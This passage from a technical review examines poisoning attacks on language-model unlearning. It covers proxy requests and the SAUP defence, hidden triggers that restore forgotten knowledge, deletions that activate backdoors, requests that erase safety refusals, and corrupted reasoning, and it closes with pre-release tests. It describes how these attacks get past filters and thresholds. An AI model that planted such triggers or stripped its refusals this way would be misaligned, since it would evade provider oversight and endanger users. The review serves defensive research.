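Li, Zhu and colleagues propose Superposition-Aware Unlearning Protection (SAUP), a defence that works before and after the unlearning update without changing the update itself. The provider keeps a list of protected entities and, when a request arrives, measures the overlap between every requested entity and every entity on the list.

To do this, it puts each name into the same set of prompts and reads the model's internal representation of the name at every layer. Comparing these representations directly would be uninformative, because in language models they all point in roughly the same direction. The provider therefore *whitens* them, which means rescaling them so that the entities vary equally in every direction. If $h_a^{(l)}$ is the representation of entity $a$ at layer $l$, and $C^{(l)}$ is the covariance of all the representations at that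 layer, the overlap between $a$ and $b$ is

$$\rho^{(l)}(a,b) = \cos\!\Big(\big(C^{(l)}\big)^{-1/2}h_a^{(l)},\ \big(C^{(l)}\big)^{-1/2}h_b^{(l)}\Big).$$

A value of 1 means the two whitened representations point in the same direction, and 0 means they are perpendicular. SAUP flags a protected entity if its overlap with any requested entity reaches 0.9 in at least one layer. This test does not depend on the requester's motive, so it also covers an honest requester who happens to name an overlapping entity.

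Whitening needs a fairly long list. If the request and the list together contain fewer entities than the representation has dimensions (4,096 in this LLaMA model), $C^{(l)}$ has no inverse, and the provider has to add a correction or more entities.

The threshold makes the score's meaning look clearer than it is. Among flagged pairs of demographic groups and requested entities on LLaMA, the average overlap was 0.9996 when the model saw only the names. When the names appeared inside questions, it was 0.263, compared with about 0.13 for unrelated pairs. The detector may therefore respond mainly to how the model processes a name on its own. Whatever the score measures, the comparison with random requests shows that it helps predict damage.

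A provider could instead wait until after the update and test the model's answers about everything on the list. Li, Zhu and colleagues compared SAUP with such a method, which flags an entity if its score has dropped by at least 0.3 and is now 0.5 or lower. The method missed between 25 and 35 per cent of the targets that SAUP's detector had flagged when it used one question per entity, and between 5 and 18 per cent when it used three. Some of the missed targets may have been undamaged, since a high overlap indicates a risk of harm and doesn't show that harm occurred.

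### How SAUP restores them

After unlearning, the provider trains the model again on correct answers about the flagged entities. Doing only this would also bring back the requested entities, because the two share directions. SAUP therefore minimises a loss with four terms:

$$\mathcal{L} = w_1 L_{\text{flag}} - w_2 L_{\text{req}} + w_3 L_{\text{other}} + w_4 L_{\text{overlap}}$$

Here $w_1$ to $w_4$ are weights. $L_{\text{flag}}$ is the ordinary training loss on the flagged entities, and $L_{\text{other}}$ is the same loss on unrelated entities, which keeps the repair from damaging them. $L_{\text{req}}$ is the loss on the requested entities that overlap with a flagged one. Its minus sign means that training uses gradient ascent on this loss, so the model continues to forget those entities. $L_{\text{overlap}}$ penalises any remaining overlap between a flagged entity and a requested one,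 in the layers where the detector found it and nearby layers. This penalty moves only the requested entity's representation, not the flagged one's.

SAUP also adjusts the gradient at each training step, similar to the gradient filters that protect a retain set during unlearning. Let $g_{\text{flag}}$ be the gradient for restoring the flagged entities and $g_{\text{req}}$ the gradient that would restore the requested ones. If the two point partly in the same direction, SAUP removes the shared part from $g_{\text{flag}}$. For example, if $g_{\text{flag}} = (1,1)$ and $g_{\text{req}} = (1,0)$, the step uses $(0,1)$. If they point in opposite directions, restoring one does not restore the other, so SAUP leaves $g_{\text{flag}}$ unchanged.

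The scores below are again averages over the three domains and two unlearning methods.

| Model and group | Before unlearning | After the proxy request | After SAUP |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, sensitive targets | 0.841 | 0.421 | 0.778 |
| LLaMA, requested entities | 0.809 | 0.401 | 0.562 |
| LLaMA, unrelated entities | 0.749 | 0.652 | 0.654 |
| Qwen, sensitive targets | 0.888 | 0.647 | 0.805 |
| Qwen, requested entities | 0.824 | 0.659 | 0.671 |
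| Qwen, unrelated entities | 0.731 | 0.663 | 0.684 |

SAUP recovered about 85 per cent of the targets' loss on LLaMA and 66 per cent on Qwen. On LLaMA, it also undid about 39 per cent of the requested forgetting. It undid close to half for requests aimed at general facts and medical terms, and about a fifth for those aimed at demographic groups. On Qwen, it undid only about 7 per cent, but the provider had removed little from that model in the first place.

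This matters most for honest requesters. Someone whose name happens to overlap with that of a protected entity would get a weaker removal than other requesters. Li, Zhu and colleagues acknowledge the trade-off, and their threat model does not allow the provider to refuse a legitimate request. They do not say how much forgetting a provider could give up and still claim to have honoured the request.

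Repairing the model based only on its answers brought back even more of the material requested for unlearning. In this comparison, which used LLaMA with NPO, both methods had the same losses for restoring, retaining and suppressing. The answer-based repair lacked the overlap penalty and the adjusted gradient, and it treated only the entities whose answers had visibly deteriorated.

| Domain | Targets, answer-based repair | Requested entities, answer-based repair | Targets, SAUP | Requested entities, SAUP |
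|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 0.797 | 0.745 | 0.740 | 0.585 |
| Medical terms | 0.805 | 0.702 | 0.785 | 0.620 |
| Demographic groups | 0.705 | 0.625 | 0.751 | 0.460 |

For general facts and medical terms, the answer-based repair restored the targets slightly better. But it also brought the requested entities back to within about 0.11 of their original scores, undoing most of the removal.

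Li, Zhu and colleagues also removed parts of the loss one at a time, using LLaMA and NPO on a subset of the demographic groups.

| Version of SAUP | Sensitive targets | Requested entities | Unrelated entities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restoring loss only | 0.883 | 0.583 | 0.650 |
| Without the overlap penalty | 0.817 | 0.450 | 0.633 |
| Without continued forgetting | 0.833 | 0.533 | 0.600 |
| Without unrelated entities | 0.767 | 0.317 | 0.517 |
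| Full method | 0.800 | 0.367 | 0.633 |

Continued gradient ascent on the requested entities contributed most to keeping them suppressed, and the overlap penalty also helped. As a trade-off, the full method recovered the targets somewhat less well. The experiment did not isolate the adjusted gradient, so its contribution is unknown.

The results don't include running times or memory figures. The check before unlearning should take fairly little compute, since the provider can store the representations of the protected entities and reuse them until the model changes. The repair requires a second round of training for every flagged request, along with reference answers for each entity involved.

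### Entities missing from the protected list

In the experiments, the protected list was the whole dataset from which the targets came, so it included every attacked entity. The attacker and the defender also used the same detector with the same threshold, which guaranteed that SAUP would flag every target. The results therefore show how well SAUP repairs damage it has already located, but give little evidence of how often it would overlook an entity at risk.

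A requester who knew the threshold could look for permitted entities with an overlap just below 0.9, which might still do considerable damage because overlap is a matter of degree. Li, Zhu and colleagues did not test this or any other adaptive attack, and they tested the repair only after attacks with direct access to the model. If an attacker instead measures overlap on a related model, the provider's detector may score some of the damaging pairs lower and miss them.

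An entity that is not on the list is neither checked nor repaired. A provider would probably include large countries, religions and well-known companies, and forget small towns, local firms and minority groups. One of the attacked entities was the Hualapai people, an indigenous tribe in Arizona, and the damaged model's answer about them was only punctuation. SAUP restored the answer because the Hualapai were in the dataset.

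The obvious remedy is a much longer list, and storage would not prevent it. One vector of 4,096 numbers for each of LLaMA's 32 layers takes about 260 kilobytes at two bytes per number, so five million entities would need about 1.3 terabytes. However, a longer list produces more flags, and each flag leads to a repair that can undo part of the requested removal. If the list included every entity in Wikidata, a large share of honest requests might trigger repairs, and the provider would then restore much of what people had asked it to forget.

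A provider could also choose what to protect separately for each request. *What Should LLMs Forget* (2026) found that unlearning did the most damage to the retained examples closest to the forget set in the model's representations, and its method trains on those examples more often during the update. This adds protection where damage is most likely without anyone deciding which entities are important, but it covers only examples in the retain set.

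Choosing neighbours by meaning would miss many of the pairs that the proxy attack exploits. For each person to be forgotten, *Opt-Out* selects as neighbours ten people whose Wikipedia pages link to the target's page and are linked from it, preferring the most viewed. MAGE finds neighbours through what the model mentions in connection with the target. The pairs that Li, Zhu and colleagues flagged had almost no wording in common, with an average lexical overlap of 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1. Their similarity in meaning was moderate, at 0.657, although there is no figure for random pairs to compare it with. *Standard vs. Modular Sampling* (2025) reports that, even for honest requests, a diverse mixture of neighbours balances forgetting and utility better than any single kind. A mixture of related entities and overlapping ones seems sensible here too, but it is untested against proxy requests.

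Checking who is entitled to make a request may protect more entities than a longer list would. The proxy attack assumes that one requester can have any of 10,000 to 100,000 entities removed. If a provider removes a person or brand only at the request of that person or the brand's owner, an attacker needs a separate accomplice for each proxy. On LLaMA, with demographic groups as the targets, a single proxy lowered the target's score by 0.117, and sixteen lowered it by 0.417. Accidental overlap would remain, since an honest person whose name overlaps with a sensitive entity's is entitled to ask.

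## Which poisoned requests aim at something other than lost utility?

Proxy requests and the Stealthy Attack (SA) both make a model worse at answering questions. Other attacks leave ordinary answers almost unchanged but plant a hidden trigger, weaken the model's refusals or corrupt its written reasoning, so clean utility and forgetting can both look normal after the update. Scope-aware Unlearning (SU) does not address these aims directly, because its extra loss term only trains the model to answer ordinary questions that appear alongside forget-set text. Nobody appears to have tested SU against any of these attacks, so predictions about it are inferences from its objective.

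### A trigger that brings forgotten knowledge back

Shang and colleagues trained models that pass the usual forgetting tests but recover the forgotten material when a prompt contains a secret phrase. Their attacker runs the unlearning instead of submitting a request. They tested four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, using the unlearning methods NPO and representation misdirection (RMU).

The table gives two scores for a 7-billion-parameter model that had to forget the Harry Potter books. One covers questions about the books, and the other measures how closely the model reproduces passages word for word.

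| Model | Questions, no trigger | Questions, trigger | Verbatim, no trigger | Verbatim, trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 45.8 | 46.3 | 99.7 | 99.7 |
| Ordinary NPO | 23.9 | 23.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| NPO with hidden trigger | 24.4 | 55.5 | 0.0 | 90.7 |
| NPO with hidden trigger, attention masked | 32.9 | 40.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Without the trigger, the tampered model is almost indistinguishable from one unlearned normally. The attack also worked on hazardous biology questions, where a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model unlearned with RMU scored 34.6 per cent without the trigger and 69.8 per cent with it, compared with 80.5 per cent before unlearning. It failed with RMU on news articles, where the verbatim score with the trigger was 33.6, no higher than the 34.1 after ordinary RMU.

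The last row of the table comes closest to testing a defence. Language models attend disproportionately to the opening positions of a prompt, known as attention sinks, and this trigger depends on them. When Shang and colleagues blocked attention to those positions, verbatim recovery disappeared, but the model still answered questions better with the trigger than without it. Forgetting also got somewhat worse. They ran this test to explain the attack and tried no standard backdoor defence.

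Another of their experiments suggests that someone who downloads an unlearned model could counter the attack more easily by adding irrelevant tokens to the start of every prompt. Three tokens cut verbatim recovery from 90.7 to 1.4, and seven brought the question score down to 27.6, with no effect on retained knowledge. An attacker who expected this could presumably train the trigger to work despite the added tokens.

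An outside requester probably could not carry out this attack with a forget set alone. The forget loss makes answers less likely, but the trigger works only if some part of the training keeps them likely when the phrase is present. Shang and colleagues put that part in the retain loss, which the provider controls. Confining the update would not help against a dishonest provider, who can leave the restriction out. SU's loss would not reveal the trigger either, because it does not measure whether a forgotten question becomes answerable under some condition.

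### Deletions that activate a dormant trigger

An outsider can plant a trigger if they also contributed to the original training data. *When Forgetting Triggers Backdoors* (Arazzi, Nocera and Vinod P., 2025) studies such an attack on image classifiers. The attacker hides a faint signal in about 5 per cent of the training images and leaves their labels correct. The signal appears in more than one class, so its associations with those classes compete and the trigger stays weak. Later the attacker asks the provider to remove unaltered images, which strengthens the signal's association with the attacker's chosen class relative to the others.

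They tested five unlearning methods on four sets of images. The trigger produced the attacker's chosen class 27 to 28 per cent of the time before unlearning and 48 to 94 per cent of the time afterwards, depending on the method and dataset. The trigger already had some effect before unlearning, since random guessing among ten classes would give 10 per cent. Some of the classifiers were also poor to begin with, and the one for the STL-10 dataset classified only about 40 per cent of the retained images correctly.

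Inspecting the forget set cannot expose the signal, because the submitted images do not contain it. Arazzi and colleagues therefore tried three defences designed for poisoned training, apparently before the unlearning request:

- Neural Cleanse looks for a small change that pushes any image into one particular class.
- Cognitive Distillation reduces each image to the pattern that determines the model's output, which can expose contaminated examples.
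- I-BAU searches for changes to which the model is oversensitive and trains that sensitivity away.

The table gives the trigger's success rate in per cent, with the unlearning method that was usually the most vulnerable.

| Defence | MNIST | FashionMNIST | CIFAR-10 | STL-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.2 | 93.4 | 92.7 | 91.7 |
| Neural Cleanse | 68.1 | 99.8 | 87.7 | 98.5 |
| Cognitive Distillation | 89.1 | 85.6 | 88.6 | 83.3 |
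| I-BAU | 71.0 | 58.1 | 59.4 | 56.9 |

Neural Cleanse never identified the right class. It relies on a trigger being strongly tied to one class, but before unlearning the signal is spread across several. The signal is more concentrated after unlearning, so running the same check on the updated model might work better, though Arazzi and colleagues do not report that test. I-BAU helped most, but the trigger still worked more than half the time.

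A narrower update might help against some versions of the attack but not others. Here the attacker requests the removal of clean images, and the marked copies that compete with the trigger appear to stay in the training data. An update confined to the submitted images might preserve that competition. In *Benign on Label, Malicious by Design* (2026), another study of image classifiers, the attacker instead asks the provider to delete the examples that suppress the trigger. Even exact retraining without those examples should activate the trigger, so the harm comes from honouring the request and no limit on scope would prevent it.

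Arazzi and colleagues believe that no defence can fully prevent an attack with a clean forget set, but they do not prove this. Li, Zhang and colleagues base their warning about auditing forget sets on this study, so applying their warning to language models means extrapolating from images.

### Requests to forget refusals

The best evidence of an outsider changing a language model's behaviour in this way concerns safety. *Refusal Is Not an Option* (Song, Kim and colleagues, 2025) assumes a requester who sees only the model's replies and knows neither the unlearning method nor the filter. The requester asks the provider to remove the model's own refusals, presented either alone or within text that resembles personal data, fake news or a copyrighted book.

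Song and colleagues attacked LLaMA 3.2 (3 billion parameters) and Phi-3-mini (3.8 billion) using requests of about 500 entries each. They then gave the models 300 harmful instructions, and the table shows the percentage of replies that a safety classifier judged unsafe. DPO trains a model to prefer one text over another. The task-vector method trains a copy of the model on the forget set, then subtracts the resulting change from the original.

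| Model and method | Before | Plain refusals | Disguised as personal data | Disguised as fake news | Disguised as copyrighted text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, DPO | 7.3 | 61.3 | 60.7 | 53.0 | 55.7 |
| LLaMA, NPO | 7.3 | 67.0 | 60.7 | 56.7 | 59.3 |
| LLaMA, task vector | 7.3 | 32.0 | 35.3 | 54.3 | 58.0 |
| Phi, DPO | 5.0 | 77.3 | 40.3 | 15.0 | 59.7 |
| Phi, NPO | 5.0 | 75.7 | 46.0 | 35.7 | 72.3 |
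| Phi, task vector | 5.0 | 25.0 | 24.3 | 53.3 | 45.0 |

The table omits gradient ascent, which often made the models answer harmful instructions with gibberish that the classifier counted as unsafe. General ability hardly changed. LLaMA's average over five benchmarks was 55.3 before unlearning and between 53.0 and 56.4 afterwards.

Requests with only fifty entries still raised the share of unsafe replies about fivefold on average, and mixing each malicious entry with ten harmless ones still raised it sixfold. Processing many people's requests in one batch therefore gives a provider little protection.

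The first filters in the study let through at least 96.9 per cent of the disguised entries. They only checked whether a text contained something the provider ought to remove, and the disguise added such content. Stronger language-model filters and a set of fixed patterns still let through at least 93 per cent.

Song and colleagues then trained a classifier to recognise refusals, which worked much better. It caught every plain refusal from LLaMA and between 84.7 and 99.4 per cent of the disguised ones, for an average of 92.7 per cent. This shows that a data filter can work when the provider knows what the poison looks like. SA can use any common word, so the provider doesn't know what to filter for.

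On LLaMA, the classifier would miss about 78 of the entries disguised as fake news and 53 of those disguised as copyrighted text. Elsewhere in the study, 50 entries were enough for a successful attack. The missed entries may be weaker than average, but Song and colleagues did not unlearn them to find out. They also report no false-alarm rate, although an honest request could easily contain a refusal, for instance if someone submits a chat log that includes their address. They did not test the classifier against an attacker who knew about it.

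### Would a narrower update protect refusals?

Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2025) report the closest test in *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment*, although it involves no malicious requester. They used NPO to remove refusals in one domain and measured whether the model still refused in others. In the experiment below, they removed refusals of prompts about public safety, then repeated the test with refusals from the other domains in the retain set. The figures are the percentage of prompts refused.

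| Domain | Mistral, before | Mistral, after | Mistral, with retained refusals | Qwen, before | Qwen, after | Qwen, with retained refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public safety (target) | 94.0 | 36.6 | 40.9 | 98.0 | 18.3 | 16.1 |
| Cybersecurity | 67.0 | 10.0 | 69.5 | 93.0 | 13.0 | 55.0 |
| Bias | 96.5 | 39.5 | 56.5 | 100 | 62.0 | 70.0 |
| Toxicity | 100 | 96.5 | 94.0 | 100 | 71.0 | 83.0 |

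Removing refusals in one domain also removed many in the others. The Mistral update used LoRA, but this did not confine the loss to the targeted domain. Including refusals in the retain data fully restored cybersecurity refusals on Mistral but left large gaps elsewhere, even with the best of the several mixtures of forget and retain data that Mushtaq and colleagues tried.

The spread was much smaller when they targeted cybersecurity. Refusals on public-safety prompts fell from 94 to 64 per cent on Mistral and from 98 to 91 per cent on Qwen, and most other domains changed little. On Mistral, the domains that lost refusals were those whose internal representations overlapped with the target's, much as with proxy requests. A provider could use that overlap to decide which refusals to retain and test.

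A provider defending against Song and colleagues' attack has the simpler aim of keeping every refusal. It could add harmful instructions from all domains to the retain set, each with a refusal as the correct answer, so that the retain loss directly opposes the poisoned entries. General text is not enough, because refusals still collapsed in Song and colleagues' DPO runs, which used Wikipedia articles as the preferred text. The provider could go further with SU by placing forget-set text before a harmful instruction and training the model to refuse. Neither approach has a published test against a malicious request.

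Another inference is that building the forget set from a name, as Li, Zhang and colleagues propose, should stop the attack in its present form, because the requester could not submit refusals.

### Wrong answers with convincing reasoning

A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before its answer, and a reader may trust the answer because the steps support it. *Towards Unveiling Vulnerabilities of Large Reasoning Models in Machine Unlearning* presents attacks that exploit that trust. The main one makes the model mislabel the sentiment of a text and give reasons that fit the wrong label. When requests covered 5 per cent of the training data, the version of this attack that alters the text succeeded about three times as often as random alterations.

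When the attacker had to prepare the request on a substitute model, the attack reached 0.85 and 0.94 of the highest success rate observed, one figure for each direction between two models. These relative figures show that the attack transfers well, but not how often it succeeds. Each test covered only 20 chosen questions, so a single question changes the success rate by 5 percentage points.

A second attack damages the model's reasoning but preserves its answers. On a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the ROUGE-L score of the reasoning fell by 40 per cent when the request covered 2 per cent of the data and by 70 per cent when it covered 10 per cent. The answers scored at least as well as before. Because ROUGE-L compares only wording, the drop shows that the reasoning changed but is somewhat weaker evidence that it got worse.

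The paper tested no defence designed against the attack, but two of the unlearning methods, gradient difference (GD) and a KL penalty, include a retain term to safeguard retained data. The second attack worked with both of these, as well as with plain gradient ascent and RMU, so an ordinary retain term is not enough to protect the reasoning. The paper reports the main attack only with gradient ascent.

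SU might protect reasoning on retained questions if its training answers included the intermediate steps. If they contained only final answers, the loss would not directly constrain how the model reaches them. Even with the steps included, protection for the attacker's chosen questions would depend on how closely they resembled those in the retain set.

### Testing the model before release

A provider can test the updated model before anyone uses it and restore the old version if something is wrong, but utility tests alone are not enough. Mushtaq and colleagues accepted an updated model only if its score on part of the MMLU test fell by less than 3 per cent, and the models that had lost most of their refusals still passed.

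Song and colleagues report the only test of a commercial provider's checks. They used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to imitate unlearning on GPT-4o, a 2024 model. Their request passed both the data screening and the validation of the trained model. The share of unsafe replies rose from 7.7 per cent to 17.0 per cent with DPO and to 16.7 per cent with an approximation of NPO. The data screening rejected three other fine-tuning attacks that were more openly harmful. The experiment shows a weakness in such checks, but because it used a fine-tuning service, it does not show that a public unlearning service exists or would fail in the same way.

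When Song and colleagues applied their refusal classifier first, it caught at least 97.7 per cent of the entries aimed at GPT-4o. Training on the remainder raised the unsafe share only to 8.7 per cent. The classifier probably did better here than on LLaMA because GPT-4o's 517 refusals had only 56 distinct wordings.

A direct comparison of refusals before and after the update should catch this attack. If $p_0$ and $p_1$ are the unsafe shares before and after, and the provider tests $n$ instructions each time, the difference in standard errors is roughly

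$$z = \frac{p_1-p_0}{\sqrt{\big(p_0(1-p_0)+p_1(1-p_1)\big)/n}}.$$

The rise from 7.7 to 17.0 per cent on 300 instructions gives a $z$ of about 3.5, which would rarely happen by chance. Most of the increases on LLaMA and Phi were far larger. A rise of less than about 5 points would be hard to distinguish from noise in a test of this size.

That limit matters because an attacker can send several small requests. Song and colleagues found that unsafe replies tended to increase over successive requests of 30 entries each. A provider that compares each version only with the previous one could miss a slow decline, so it should also compare each version with the model from before any requests. If the model fails the test, more safety training could restore the refusals, but Song and colleagues only discuss this option and argue that it takes too many resources to repeat after every request.

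Hidden triggers are harder to test for because the tester does not know the phrase. Shang and colleagues recommend testing forgotten questions with a range of possible triggers and publishing the results with the model. Their trigger still worked after small changes in wording, so a tester would not have to guess it exactly. They do not measure how often such a search would succeed, and a failed search would not prove that the model has no hidden trigger.

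Corrupted reasoning presents a similar problem if it is limited to the attacker's chosen questions. If 20 of a million possible questions are affected, a random test of 1,000 would include at least one of them only about 2 per cent of the time. Checking whether the reasoning supports the answer would not help against the main attack, which is designed to pass that check.
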